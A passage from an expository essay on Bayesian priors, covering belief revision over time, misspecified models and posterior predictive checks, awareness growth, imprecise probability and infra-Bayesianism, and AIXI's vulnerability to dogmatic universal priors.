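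In *Continuing on*, Titelbaum (2015) suggests that changing beliefs without new evidence undermines reasoning that takes time. An analyst who spends a week estimating cancer rates for 3,000 counties relies on Monday's results when she compares counties on Friday. If she changed her prior on Wednesday for no reason, her comparisons would partly reflect the day on which she reached each county. A related argument is that people need stable priors to carry out long-term plans. Ye replies that people have some beliefs on which no plans depend. Even when a belief does spoil a plan, it may be inconvenient rather than irrational.

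Ye considers the argument from accuracy the most important. One common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If you think an event has probability p, the score you expect from a forecast of q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. So, as with log loss, you expect your own probability to score better than any other. Statisticians call such scores strictly proper.

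After 9 heads in 10 tosses, the forecaster with the Beta(50,50) prior expects a score of 0.249 from her own forecast of 0.54 and 0.337 from the rival forecast of 0.83. The forecaster with the Beta(1,1) prior expects 0.139 from her own forecast of 0.83 and 0.227 from the rival forecast of 0.54. Each expects switching to worsen her score by 0.088. By the same reasoning, anyone with a coherent prior, even a very foolish one, expects her own forecasts to score best. The argument therefore shows only that she can't expect another particular prior to be more accurate on the evidence she has, not that her own prior is worth keeping.

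### Changing a prior to learn more

Ye accepts that accuracy is the goal and that the score should be strictly proper, but argues that a person who also cares about her future accuracy may sometimes do better by changing her prior. He compares this to ordering lunch. A chicken salad is sure to give you 1 unit of pleasure, while a duck-egg soup is equally likely to give you 5 or −5. The salad is the better choice for a single lunch. But if you will be back next week, you can order the soup today to learn whether to order it again. The expected total over the two lunches is then 3, compared with 2 for having the salad twice.

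In Ye's main example, your prior gives each of two possible worlds a probability of 1/2. God promises to tell you which world is real if you first change your prior to 1/3 and 2/3. Ye scores accuracy by adding the squared errors for both worlds and putting a minus sign in front, so higher scores are better and zero is perfect.

| Choice | Expected accuracy today | Expected accuracy later | Total |
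|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 1/2 and 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| Change to 1/3 and 2/3 | −5/9 | 0 | −5/9 |

Judged by your current beliefs, the change loses 1/18 today and gains 1/2 later. Even if God might break the promise and leave you stuck with the new prior, the change would still be worthwhile as long as the chance of hearing the answer was above 1/5.

But the example gives no reason to think the new prior is better. Changing to 2/3 and 1/3 would have done equally well if God had asked for that instead. All the benefit comes from the information, so the argument works only if the change affects what you learn. The coin forecasters see the same tosses whatever they believe, so changing their prior has a drawback and no benefit, as the original argument implies.

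Ye agrees that the argument doesn't apply when information arrives regardless of what a person believes, or when she has little time left to learn. But he thinks it applies to some real people. Psychologists have found that people are better at spotting flaws in reasoning that goes against their beliefs, so someone who gives up an opinion for a while may notice what was wrong with it. A scientist who becomes confident in a theory may also run experiments that she wouldn't have run if she had stayed neutral. An ideally rational agent wouldn't need to change her beliefs to get these benefits, because she could examine her own reasoning fairly and run any experiment worth running. Ye accepts that the argument may be limited to imperfect agents and calls such advice "second-best epistemology".

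Another objection is that a person who changes her prior to gain information holds a belief that her present evidence doesn't support. Ye replies that such changes should become rarer as an inquiry goes on and there is less left to learn. He compares this to a common method in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries random actions often at first and less often later.

*Don't Stop Believing* (Carr, 2015) points out that if rationality required every action that raises expected accuracy, it would require us to read all of Wikipedia. Likewise, accepting God's offer might be sensible without being a rational way to form a belief.

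Carr discusses an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a device replaces your opinions on a subject with those of someone better informed. In Carr's version, a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have a 3/4 chance of heads. You learn that it landed heads, while a colleague who started with the same prior learns whether it is fair. If the Brier score is added up over the four possible combinations of coin and result, you expect a penalty of 0.48 if you keep your own opinions and 0.275 if you take your colleague's. This doesn't contradict the accuracy argument, because you don't know in advance which opinions you will get. Carr thinks that a defender of conditioning could either deny that the swap is rational in the relevant sense or adopt a looser rule. But in this example you and your colleague exchange evidence, and the prior you share stays the same.

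### Correcting an old mistake

A person may also want to depart from her earlier beliefs because she reached them by mistake, as the forecaster did when she muddled her records after ten tosses. Meacham shows that she can't recover by ordinary conditioning, however we interpret the rule. If the rule applies only to her latest beliefs, she must carry the mistake forward. If it applies to all her earlier beliefs at once, she must give heads both the mistaken probability, 3/13, and the correct one, 11/13, which is impossible. A weaker version requires only that her beliefs at different times fit together, but since she has already made the mistake, she can satisfy it only by carrying the mistake forward.

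Conditioning an ur-prior on all the agent's evidence gives the correct answer, because the calculation doesn't use her mistaken beliefs. But whether this rule corrects mistakes in general, and whether the ur-prior can change, depends on what an ur-prior is.

| What the ur-prior is | Does the rule correct past updating errors? | Can the ur-prior change? |
|---|---|---|
| The person's initial beliefs | Yes | No |
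| Any function that fits all her beliefs and evidence over time | No | No |
| Her current standards of evidence | Yes | Yes |

The middle version fails because a person who has made a mistake may have no function that fits all her beliefs. If so, nothing she believes later can satisfy the rule.

Meacham prefers the version based on standards of evidence, with the extra condition that the standards themselves must be rational. Unlike ordinary conditioning, this version lets a person change her confidence in a theory because she has changed what she values in theories. Suppose the evidence doesn't distinguish between two theories, one of which is simpler while the other unifies more phenomena. Someone who comes to care more about unification may reasonably become more confident in the second theory without learning anything new about the world.

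Meacham admits that his rule does not govern how standards may change. He suggests that there may be no rules for this, or that they may belong to another part of the theory. If there are none, the observer of the mind-reader could become 99.9% sure by adopting standards more favorable to mind-reading, as long as those standards were rational. The rule would then correct errors of calculation but do little about Cox's worry.

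### Whether earlier beliefs bind later ones

If a person's beliefs should depend only on her current standards and evidence, she has no obligation to keep them consistent with her past beliefs. Hedden accepts this conclusion and holds that what she ought to believe now never depends directly on what she believed before. In his view, her past beliefs have no more bearing on it than another person's do.

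Hedden's example is Fickle Frank, a physicist who changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day. Frank seems irrational, while physicists at a conference who hold the same variety of views do not. Hedden says this is only because the physicists have different evidence. He accepts Uniqueness, so he thinks there is one rational prior and that everyone should condition it on their current evidence. Frank's evidence hardly changes during the day, so his opinions shouldn't either. On this view, anyone should replace a wrong prior at once and keep the right one.

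This gives no practical guidance to someone who can't tell which prior is right. Hedden doubts that any finite list of formal principles could identify it, and thinks a set of priors may describe the rational state better than a single one. Someone who shares his view of time but rejects Uniqueness would find it harder to explain why Frank is irrational, since Frank might hold a permissible opinion at every moment. Hedden mentions the fallback view that it is irrational to be disposed to abandon your opinions as Frank does, but notes that this view may sometimes allow dramatic changes.

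One reason for ignoring past beliefs is that people forget. If you were once certain that you had cereal for breakfast and can no longer remember, it seems reasonable to become less sure. Ordinary conditioning doesn't allow this, because it never lowers a probability of 1. Carr replies that forgetting is still a failing, like not seeing all the consequences of your beliefs. No person can avoid either, but an ideal reasoner would. Carr also argues that Hedden's approach excuses too much. Suppose a man reads a study that counts against his opinion about capital punishment and immediately forgets it completely. His present beliefs may fit his present evidence perfectly, but he seems to have done something wrong in moving from his earlier beliefs to his present ones.

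In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) tries to show that earlier beliefs can matter even when a person forgets nothing. In the example, you and your friend Pedro go to sleep, and somebody tosses a coin with a 99% chance of heads. If it lands heads, a machine splits Pedro into 99 copies. If it lands tails, the machine splits you instead. All 100 people then wake up in identical rooms, and you notice that you aren't a Pedro.

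Before you fell asleep, you were 99% sure of heads. Nothing you see on waking is a surprise, so Schwarz thinks you should still be 99% sure. But suppose you consider only your present evidence and treat yourself as equally likely to be any of the 100 people. Your chance of not being a Pedro is 1% if the coin landed heads and 99% if it landed tails. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities of heads (0.99) and tails (0.01) gives equal results, so you should now be only 50% sure of heads. Your confidence would have fallen that far because of news you had fully expected. Schwarz admits that he has little hope of persuading someone already committed to the other answer.

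He also thinks that Hedden's side misunderstands conditioning. In his view, it is a rule about how a state of mind should develop. It doesn't require you to look up what you used to believe and adopt a revised version of it, which would be a strange thing to ask of someone who had forgotten. If a creature were made by stitching together one-second pieces of many different rational people in random order, each piece might be perfectly rational, but we wouldn't recognise the whole as a rational agent, or even as an agent.

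Schwarz's own principle is that news should leave a belief unchanged if you had already rationally judged that it would have no bearing on that belief. This rules out the forecaster's jump from 0.54 to 0.83 if she made it only because she disliked the lower number. But he allows that there may be exceptions, such as for people who have reason to doubt their own rationality or who acquire new concepts. If the forecaster discovered that she had chosen Beta(50,50) because she was tired and misread her notes, she could reasonably claim the first exception.

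## When the prior leaves out the truth

Schwarz's other exception was for people who acquire new concepts. A forecaster needs that exception when her prior gives the true hypothesis no probability because she never thought of it. Statisticians call a prior misspecified when no hypothesis in its support describes the process that produces the data. Conditioning can't fix this, because it never raises a probability of zero. Misspecification is very common. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, write that they have never seen a model that contained the whole truth or, in social science, one that came close.

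### The least bad hypothesis

Suppose a device strictly alternates between heads and tails. A forecaster assumes it is a coin with some fixed chance of heads, θ, and starts with the uniform prior. Her forecasts therefore follow Laplace's rule, and they stay near 1/2 as the results alternate. After 1,000 tosses, half of them heads, she is 95% sure that θ is between 0.469 and 0.531. After a million, she is 95% sure that it is between 0.499 and 0.501. She grows more confident that θ is close to 1/2, even though every hypothesis she considers is false.

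She settles on 1/2 because it has the lowest log loss of the hypotheses available to her. It loses 1 bit per toss on this sequence, while a chance of 0.6 loses 1.029 bits on average. The difference adds up to 29 bits over 1,000 tosses, so a chance of 1/2 gives the data about 700 million times the probability that 0.6 does. In general, after n observations and before rescaling the weights to add to one,

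weight of H ≈ prior weight of H × 2^(−n × extra loss of H)

The extra loss of a hypothesis H is the number of bits per observation that H is expected to lose beyond the best hypothesis in the support. If the extra loss is positive, H's posterior probability shrinks exponentially, even if the best hypothesis predicts poorly.

*The Bayesian Way* gives this result for a finite list of hypotheses with a single best member. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* extends it to much larger models. However, Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) use examples in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* to show that the result needs further assumptions for these larger models.

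If two hypotheses tie for best, the forecaster may never settle on one. Suppose a coin is fair, but she considers only two chances of heads, 0.4 and 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on how many more heads than tails she has seen. After 10,000 tosses, that difference is usually large enough to make her more than 99% sure of one of the two. With more tosses, the lead will switch between heads and tails, and she will keep switching between near certainty in one hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

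The hypothesis with the lowest log loss may also be wrong about what matters to the forecaster. In the alternating example, she is right that half the tosses land heads. But she thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the next 100 tosses will contain exactly 50 heads, when alternation guarantees it. Gelman and Shalizi say that misspecification can affect the quantities a scientist cares about anywhere from not at all to profoundly. A reasoner who relies only on conditioning can't detect the problem from her posterior, because she is certain that the truth is in her prior's support.

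### Checking and rebuilding

Gelman and Shalizi recommend testing the fitted model against the data and changing it if it fails. Their main tool is the posterior predictive check. The analyst draws values for the unknown quantities from the posterior, uses them to simulate a dataset the same size as the real one, and repeats this thousands of times. She then picks a feature of the data, called a test statistic, and checks whether its value in the real dataset is unusual compared with its values in the simulated ones.

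Nalborczyk, in *Checking the asumption of independence in binomial trials using posterior predictive checking*, gives the example of a psychologist who offers 90 half-hour appointments over five days. People turn up for 55 of them. In her model, each person turns up with the same probability, independently of the others. With a Beta(2,2) prior, the posterior is Beta(57,37), with mean 0.61.

If the appointments are independent, people who turn up and people who don't should be fairly well mixed. The test statistic is the number of switches between the two in the sequence of appointments. The real data contain 28 switches. Nalborczyk simulated 10,000 datasets, which had 42 switches on average, and only 71 of them had 28 or fewer. This proportion, 0.0071, is called a posterior predictive p-value. A value this low suggests that the model is missing something, which seems to be the time of day.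 People were less likely to come early, late or around lunchtime, so absences bunched together. Nalborczyk suggests a new model in which appointments at similar hours have similar probabilities.

The result depends on which statistic the analyst chooses. The forecaster with the alternating device would learn nothing by counting heads, but two other statistics would immediately show that her model is wrong.

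| Statistic for 1,000 tosses | Real data | Typical simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 500 | 500, give or take 22 |
| Switches between heads and tails | 999 | 499, give or take 16 |
| Longest run of one result | 1 | about 10 |

Gelman and Shalizi usually prefer graphs to p-values, because a graph can show that a model is wrong and also suggest what is wrong with it. In one of their examples, Gelman and a colleague studied what happens when American states redraw their electoral districts. Their first model assumed that redrawing the map shifted the balance between the parties by the same amount everywhere. A graph showed that this was wrong, because a state's earlier partisan bias predicted its later bias much better where the map had stayed the same. In the new model, the main effect of redistricting was to reduce bias, whichever party the old map had favoured. The researchers could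 reject the first model before specifying the second, whereas comparing posterior probabilities requires both models from the start.

The usual objection is that this procedure uses the data twice, first to fit the model and then to test it. Fitting pulls the model towards the data, which makes the data look less surprising than they should. With the uniform prior, a forecaster who sees 900 heads in 1,000 tosses will simulate datasets with about 899 heads on average, and one who sees 500 will simulate datasets with about 500, so the number of heads will never count against the model. The effect is weaker for most statistics, but their p-values still tend to cluster around 1/2 even when the model is true. According to *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022), the checks can therefore fail to detect misspecification.

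*Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) proposes fitting the model to one part of the data and testing it on the rest. Each part then contains less data than the whole. If the psychologist fitted her model to the first three days and tested it on the last two, she would find 13 switches where the model predicts about 16. Chance alone would produce 13 or fewer about one time in five, so she would probably keep a model that the full check rejected.

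A less wasteful method leaves out one observation at a time and checks how well a model fitted to the others predicts it. If the model is right, the real value should fall below the middle of its forecast about half the time, in the lowest tenth about a tenth of the time, and so on. But each observation helps to fit the models that predict the others, so the results aren't independent. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, prove that this dependence matters in finite samples. Standard tests ignore it and so reject too few models. Tesso and Vehtari propose tests that allow for it, which detected bad models much better in their experiments.

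Gelman is less worried about false alarms and missed detections. In *Comment* (2008), he tells two developers of such methods that he already knows his model is wrong, so he has no use for a fixed probability of rejecting a true one. He wants to know how the model differs from the data. This is a fair answer for an analyst exploring a dataset, but it is less helpful to someone who has to decide whether a model is safe to rely on, since a model can also pass because the check was too weak to catch its faults. Gelman and Shalizi accept that passing is good evidence only if the check would probably have caught a serious fault.

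The bigger problem is that the method depends on abilities that the Bayesian calculation doesn't supply. Someone has to think of counting switches, and then of the time of day. Even if rebuilding a model is legitimate, the procedure doesn't determine what the next model should be or how much to believe it.

### Adding a hypothesis after the evidence

Suppose the forecaster with the alternating device has seen 20 tosses when the idea of strict alternation occurs to her. Conditioning on the tosses would change nothing, because she is already certain of them. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. A standard example is the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers had known to be anomalous for decades before Einstein's theory of gravity explained it.

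She could instead ask how much weight she would have given alternation if she had thought of it at the start. If she says one in a thousand, she should now be 99.95% sure that the device alternates, but only 0.2% sure if she says one in a billion. Both starting weights can seem modest, and she has to choose between them when she already knows how well the new hypothesis fits.

Economists and philosophers describe her as becoming more aware. The best-known rule for this is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013. As Schipper (2022) states it in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, when someone becomes aware of a new possibility, the relative probabilities of the old ones stay the same. For example, a patient thinks he has disease A, B or C, with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. He then hears of a fourth disease,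 D, that would explain his symptoms. If he gives D a probability of 20%, the others must fall to 40%, 20% and 20%, so that A remains twice as probable as B or C. The rule doesn't determine the probability of D, which is again up to him.

*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) extends the idea to someone who learns a fact and the concepts needed to understand it at the same time. The patient's doctor tells him that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. The patient had no probability for C2, so he can't condition in the usual way. Piermont's rule lets him first divide C's probability between the variants and then condition on the absence of C2.

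| Disease | Before the call | After dividing C equally | After ruling out C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/7 |
| C1 | part of C | 1/8 | 1/7 |
| C2 | part of C | 1/8 | 0 |

He didn't have to divide C equally, and depending on how he divides it, the final probability of A can be anything from 1/2 to 2/3. The rule constrains him even less if the new concept divides all the old possibilities. If the doctor tells him that he carries a gene he has never heard of, his old beliefs imply nothing about how common the gene is among people with A, B or C. The news could then justify almost any probabilities for the three diseases. Piermont thinks this is right, because such evidence amounts to a change of paradigm.

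### Should the old ratios stay the same?

Reverse Bayesianism has some awkward consequences. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, discusses an example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You are staying with Bob, who is a tenant, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is equally likely to be Bob or his landlord, so "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" each have a probability of 1/2. Then it occurs to you that there might be a second tenant. Reverse Bayesianism requires the ratio between those two probabilities to stay at one to one, so the probability that the second tenant is singing must be zero.

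We could avoid this by applying the rule only to the most specific possibilities the person had considered, such as Bob and the landlord. Pettigrew has a counterexample to that version too. You think your friend Jan is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and then you learn that there are two kinds of liberal. If you don't know how common any of these views are, you might reasonably give each of the four a probability of 1/4. The probability that Jan is a liberal then rises from 1/3 to 1/2, while the probability that she is a conservative falls from 1/3 to 1/4. This example is less convincing than Mahtani's because it relies on giving equal weights to whatever possibilities you can list, and the cube factory showed how arbitrary such lists can be. But Pettigrew only needs the new probabilities to be permissible.

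Discovering a new possibility can also be evidence. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) describes someone who believes he understands a situation fully, sees another person act strangely, and concludes that she is irrational. He then becomes aware of something he had overlooked. Although he has learned nothing about her, he now has reason to think that he missed other things too, and that she may have had a good reason for what she did.

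Pettigrew asks whether the arguments for conditioning could be adapted to produce a better rule. He examines six, based on bets, plans and expected accuracy. All six support conditioning when a person gains evidence, but they have different implications when she becomes aware of a new possibility. Some place no limits on her new beliefs. Others require her old beliefs to be an average of the beliefs she might come to have, but they allow a bizarre response to one discovery if she would have balanced it with another bizarre response to a different discovery. The rest forbid any change in her old probabilities when a possibility divides into finer ones, which rules out the reasonable response to the news about liberals. If the new possibility lies outside everything she had considered, even these arguments place no limits on her new beliefs.

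This is difficult partly because nobody can plan for a particular new idea. You can decide today what to believe if the next toss lands heads, but you can't decide what to believe if you later think of a second tenant, because to make that plan you would already have to think of him. Pettigrew concludes that awareness growth is much less constrained than learning from evidence. He suggests that a person is bound by her prior only while she still sees the world through it. A new idea may change how she sees things, usually on just a few subjects, and she may then choose another prior and condition it on everything she knows. He thinks there is no norm for when this should happen. If he is right, the forecaster with the alternating device may choose either one in a thousand or one in a billion.

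### Leaving room for the unknown

She might have done better to reserve some probability from the start for "something I haven't thought of". *Beliefs About the Unobserved* (de Canson, 2020) argues that everyone should do this, since nobody should be completely certain about what she hasn't observed. On this view, a new idea always describes part of the reserve in more detail.

Gelman and Shalizi doubt that a reserve can help a statistician much. To update it, she needs to know how probable the data are if the truth is something she hasn't thought of, and she has no obvious way to work this out. Even if she could, they say, including the reserve would generally change the rest of the posterior substantially.

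In some problems, a person can at least estimate how often new things will turn up. Schipper discusses a formula from the study of undiscovered species:

P(next object is of a new kind) = (αk + θ) / (n + θ)

Here n is the number of objects seen so far and k is the number of different kinds among them. θ now stands for a number that raises the initial expectation of novelty, rather than a coin's chance of heads, and α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, controls how strongly past novelties suggest future ones. Suppose a naturalist has caught 20 butterflies of 6 species. If α is 0 and θ is 1, the chance that the next is a new species is 1/21, or about 5%. If α is 1/2 and θ is still 1, the chance is 4/21, or about 19%. Schipper shows that beliefs of this form satisfy reverse Bayesianism. The naturalist can use them to estimate the chance of a new species but not to predict what it will look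 like, and she still has to choose α and θ.

### Abandoning a model after a surprise

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, model a person who has a current set of beliefs about what causes what, plus backup beliefs for every case in which the current ones fail. She conditions as usual until she observes something to which her current beliefs gave a probability of zero, then replaces them with the backup for that case. She needn't know her backups in advance, since they are only the modellers' description of how she would react.

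Their main example is a governor in colonial India who pays a bounty for dead cobras. He is certain that people will hunt the snakes and that the cobra population will fall. Instead, people breed cobras to collect the money, some of the snakes escape, and the cobra population rises. He can't explain this with his existing beliefs, so he adopts a causal model that includes breeding and withdraws the bounty.

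The governor is lucky that his mistake produces something he thought impossible. The forecaster never sees such a thing from the alternating device, because any chance of heads strictly between 0 and 1 gives every finite sequence some probability. She could watch a million alternating tosses without triggering a backup. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar case, in which someone repeatedly chooses between a left and a right lever that each pay out half the time. She is sure that one pays 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. If she pulls the right-hand lever for long enough, she finds that it pays half the time and concludes that the left one is better. She switches to the left lever, finds the same thing, and switches back. Her beliefs allow for both payouts and failures, so nothing she sees ever makes her abandon them.

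The model also does not explain where good backup beliefs come from. The governor recovers only because the modellers gave him the true causal model as his backup.

### Keeping a set of priors

A third approach is to allow for not knowing the missing hypothesis instead of looking for it. In imprecise probability, an agent's beliefs are represented by a set of probability distributions. For example, someone might believe only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7. The set is usually convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two distributions in it.

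She can make decisions using the maximin rule. She works out the lowest expected value of each option over the whole set, then chooses the option for which this is highest. If a ticket that pays £1 on heads costs 50p, its expected profit could be as low as −10p. For a similar ticket on tails, it could be as low as −20p. She therefore buys neither, though she would pay up to 40p for the ticket on heads. Someone with a single probability of 0.55 for heads would pay 50p for it.

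Infra-Bayesianism, developed by the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, applies this idea to agents that learn over time. Kosoy explained the motivation to Filan in the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. An agent may understand one part of its environment but have no good hypothesis about another. With an ordinary prior, its ignorance about the second part can ruin its beliefs about the first.

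Suppose an agent sees a sequence of binary digits in which 90% of the digits in even positions are 1s, but only 10% of those in odd positions are. Its prior contains just two hypotheses. The first is that every digit has a 90% chance of being 1, and the second is that every digit is a fair coin toss. The first is exactly right about the even positions, but it is so wrong about the odd ones that it loses an average of 3.5 bits on each pair of digits, while the second loses 2. The agent soon becomes almost certain of the second hypothesis, so its predictions no longer reflect the real pattern in the even positions.

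An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify that 90% of the digits in even-numbered positions are 1s and leave the odd-numbered positions unspecified. The hypothesis is the set of all distributions that meet this condition, whatever they imply about the other digits. Suppose the agent can bet £1 to win £1 on any digit. Betting on 1 at every even-numbered position has an expected profit of 80p per bet under every distribution in the set, while any bet on an odd-numbered position has an expected loss under some of them. The maximin policy is therefore to bet on 1 at the even-numbered positions and not to bet on the others.

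The guarantee that Kosoy describes holds because the agent takes the minimum over every environment in the set. If the real environment is in the set, the agent's expected utility is at least that minimum. Averaging the distributions in the set would lose this guarantee because it would leave the agent with a single prior. That prior might, for example, treat the odd digits as fair coin tosses when only a third of them are 1s.

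Kosoy thinks this matters especially when the environment contains other minds. If two agents' priors each included an exact model of the other agent, each model would have to contain the other model. At least one of the priors must therefore leave out the truth, however carefully anyone chooses it.

### When learning makes beliefs vaguer

If you use a set of priors, evidence can make your belief vaguer whatever the evidence turns out to be. Statisticians call this dilation. Suppose you toss a fair coin and, separately, a coin about which you know nothing, so its chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Somebody looks at both and tells you whether they match. Before you hear the answer, the probability that the fair coin landed heads is exactly 1/2. If the second coin's chance of heads is y, that probability becomes y if the coins match and 1 − y if they don't. Either way, it could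 now be anything from 0 to 1.

Dilation can give people a reason to avoid free information. Before learning whether the coins match, you would pay 40p for a ticket that pays £1 if the fair coin landed heads, since your expected profit is 10p. Afterwards, your lowest expected profit is −40p, so under maximin you would refuse the ticket. You would therefore pay nearly 10p to avoid finding out.

One remedy is to judge whole plans instead of separate decisions. Buying the ticket whatever you hear has an expected profit of 10p for every value of y, because what you lose with one answer you gain with the other. Filan describes the infra-Bayesian update rule as a way of making people stick to such plans, so that when you learn something, you still want to do what you had planned to do on learning it. Kosoy notes that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already found an equivalent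 rule. The rule solves the problem with the ticket, but your probability for the fair coin is as vague as before.

The other common objection is that maximin is too cautious, because the minimum expected result it guarantees can be too low to be worth much. Suppose a £1 ticket pays £100 if it wins, and all you know is that its chance of winning is between 0.5% and 99%. The lowest expected profit is −50p, so under maximin you refuse the ticket, even if it is a bargain under almost every distribution in the set.

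A very large set can also make learning impossible. If the set contains every Beta(a, b) prior, then even after 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, the forecast probability of heads on the next toss can be as close as you like to 0 or 1, because some priors in the set are equivalent to having already seen millions of tails, and others millions of heads. If the set contains only the priors for which a and b add up to 2, the forecasts range from 0.75 to 0.92 after 9 heads in 10 tosses, and from 0.898 to 0.900 after 900 in 1,000. This smaller set works well for learning, but somebody has to choose the total of 2. Every prior in it also still assumes a coin with a fixed chance of heads, so the set is no better than the single uniform prior for detecting that a device alternates between heads and tails.

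## Priors in agents that act

Most of the forecasters so far have predicted coin tosses made by someone else. They saw the results whatever they believed, so a poor prior usually caused little more than some early errors. When an agent acts on its predictions, its actions also determine which data it will see, and a poor prior can lead it to avoid the data that would correct that prior.

Suppose a gambler has 100 pulls left and two levers to choose from. The left lever pays £1 half the time. The right lever either always pays £1 or never pays, and she gives "always" a prior probability of p. One pull would tell her which it is. If it pays, she will stay with it and collect £100. If it doesn't, she will go back to the left lever for the other 99 pulls and can expect £49.50. Ignoring the right lever would bring her about £50, so it is worth trying only if

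100p + 49.5(1 − p) > 50

which means that p must be above 1/101. With a prior of 2%, she tries the lever and learns the truth. With a prior of 0.5%, she never touches it, and after 100 pulls she still gives "always" a probability of 0.5%. If the lever does always pay, this costs her about £50. Someone with the same prior who only had to predict the lever's payouts while another person pulled it would lose at most 7.6 bits, however long the game went on.

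With 200 pulls left, even the sceptical gambler would have tried the right lever. But theorists usually assume that agents discount the future. If a payout is worth 1% less to her with each pull she waits, the threshold is 1/101 on every pull, and she never tries the lever however long she plays.

### AIXI

Hutter extended Solomonoff's theory to agents in 2000 with a model called AIXI. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI gives every computable environment a weight from a universal prior, conditions on everything that has happened so far, and takes the action with the highest expected total of discounted future rewards. AIXI is uncomputable, but many people regarded it as the ideal intelligent agent. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI's position to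 that of someone playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and learns about it only from the screen.

Laurent Orseau's *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) pointed out that acting on predictions creates new difficulties. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but it may never learn the rewards of those it avoids.

### The dogmatic prior

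Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how badly this can go. They start with an ordinary universal prior and any computable policy (a rule, such as "do nothing", that fixes the agent's action after every possible history). They then construct a punishing environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts for as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation.

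The dogmatic prior gives weight 1/2 to the punishing environment and ε/2 to the ordinary prior, where ε is a small number. These weights sum to less than one, which the theory allows. Rescaled to sum to one, they become 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). Every computable environment still has positive weight, so this is a universal prior.

If ε = 0.001, the punishing environment is about 99.9% probable. The policy might earn an average reward of 0.2, while the best alternative is expected to earn 0.9 under the ordinary prior.

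| Choice | Reward in the punishing environment | Reward predicted by the ordinary prior | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the policy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Deviate | 0 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |

Even if the ordinary prior predicted the maximum reward of 1 for deviating, the expected reward would be just under 0.001. The agent therefore follows the policy for as long as it expects a reward of more than ε from doing so.

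Ten heads in a row would overcome odds of a thousand to one against a two-headed coin. But here the two hypotheses give the same probability to everything the agent sees while it follows the policy:

P(history | punishing environment) / P(history | ordinary prior) = 1

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio, so they stay at a thousand to one forever. A single deviation followed by a reward would rule out the punishing environment, but the agent never risks deviating.

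Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, discussed the result on LessWrong in *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*. A commenter imagined an agent that endlessly prints "I am stupid" because of such a prior. Its owners could try withholding all reward until it had nothing to lose by printing something else. But if ε is small enough, an occasional stray reward, perhaps from a cosmic ray hitting the hardware, might keep it printing the same sentence.

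### Why no invariance theorem can help

The machine that defines this dogmatic prior needs only about 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. If a predictor used this prior, the invariance theorem would limit its extra loss to about 10 bits over its whole life. For AIXI, the same change determines its first action and perhaps every later one. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI get almost exactly the same reward as that policy in every environment. Changing the machine can therefore make the agent lose nearly all the reward it could have had, and no theorem can limit that loss to a small constant.

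In one example, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic AIXI following a policy that gets only every third digit right scores 1/3, while random guessing scores 1/2 on average. An AIXI that cared only about the next reward would do well here, because the threat of losing later rewards couldn't influence it.

The result also undermines a proposed measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the top score if its prior uses the same machine as the measure. With a dogmatic prior, it can score close to the minimum, and if the measure uses certain machines, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Using the measure to choose between priors would therefore require choosing a prior first.

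Leike and Hutter consider allowing only machines that can imitate a reference machine, and be imitated by it, with short programs. This would rule out a dogmatic prior built around a complicated policy, but not one built around a very short policy such as "do nothing", and someone would still have to choose the reference machine. One of Armstrong's readers suspected that the problem would arise only with a language designed to cause it. Armstrong suspected the same but noted that this wasn't a proof.

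Other readers thought the agent was sensible, since anybody who was 99.9% sure of eternal punishment would conform. They are right by Lindley's standard of coherence. Armstrong replied that the punishment is probable only because somebody picked a strange language, but this is a criticism of the prior, and coherence alone does not support that criticism.

A second construction, the indifference prior, makes an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps regard all actions as equally good. Its machine reads m random digits at the start of each program and uses one at each step to decide whether to swap the agent's two possible actions. Each action is as likely to be swapped as not, so the agent expects the same rewards whatever it does. This prior is less worrying than the dogmatic one because its machine has no programs of m digits or fewer and the construction fails if the agent's lifetime increases.

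### Making the agent explore

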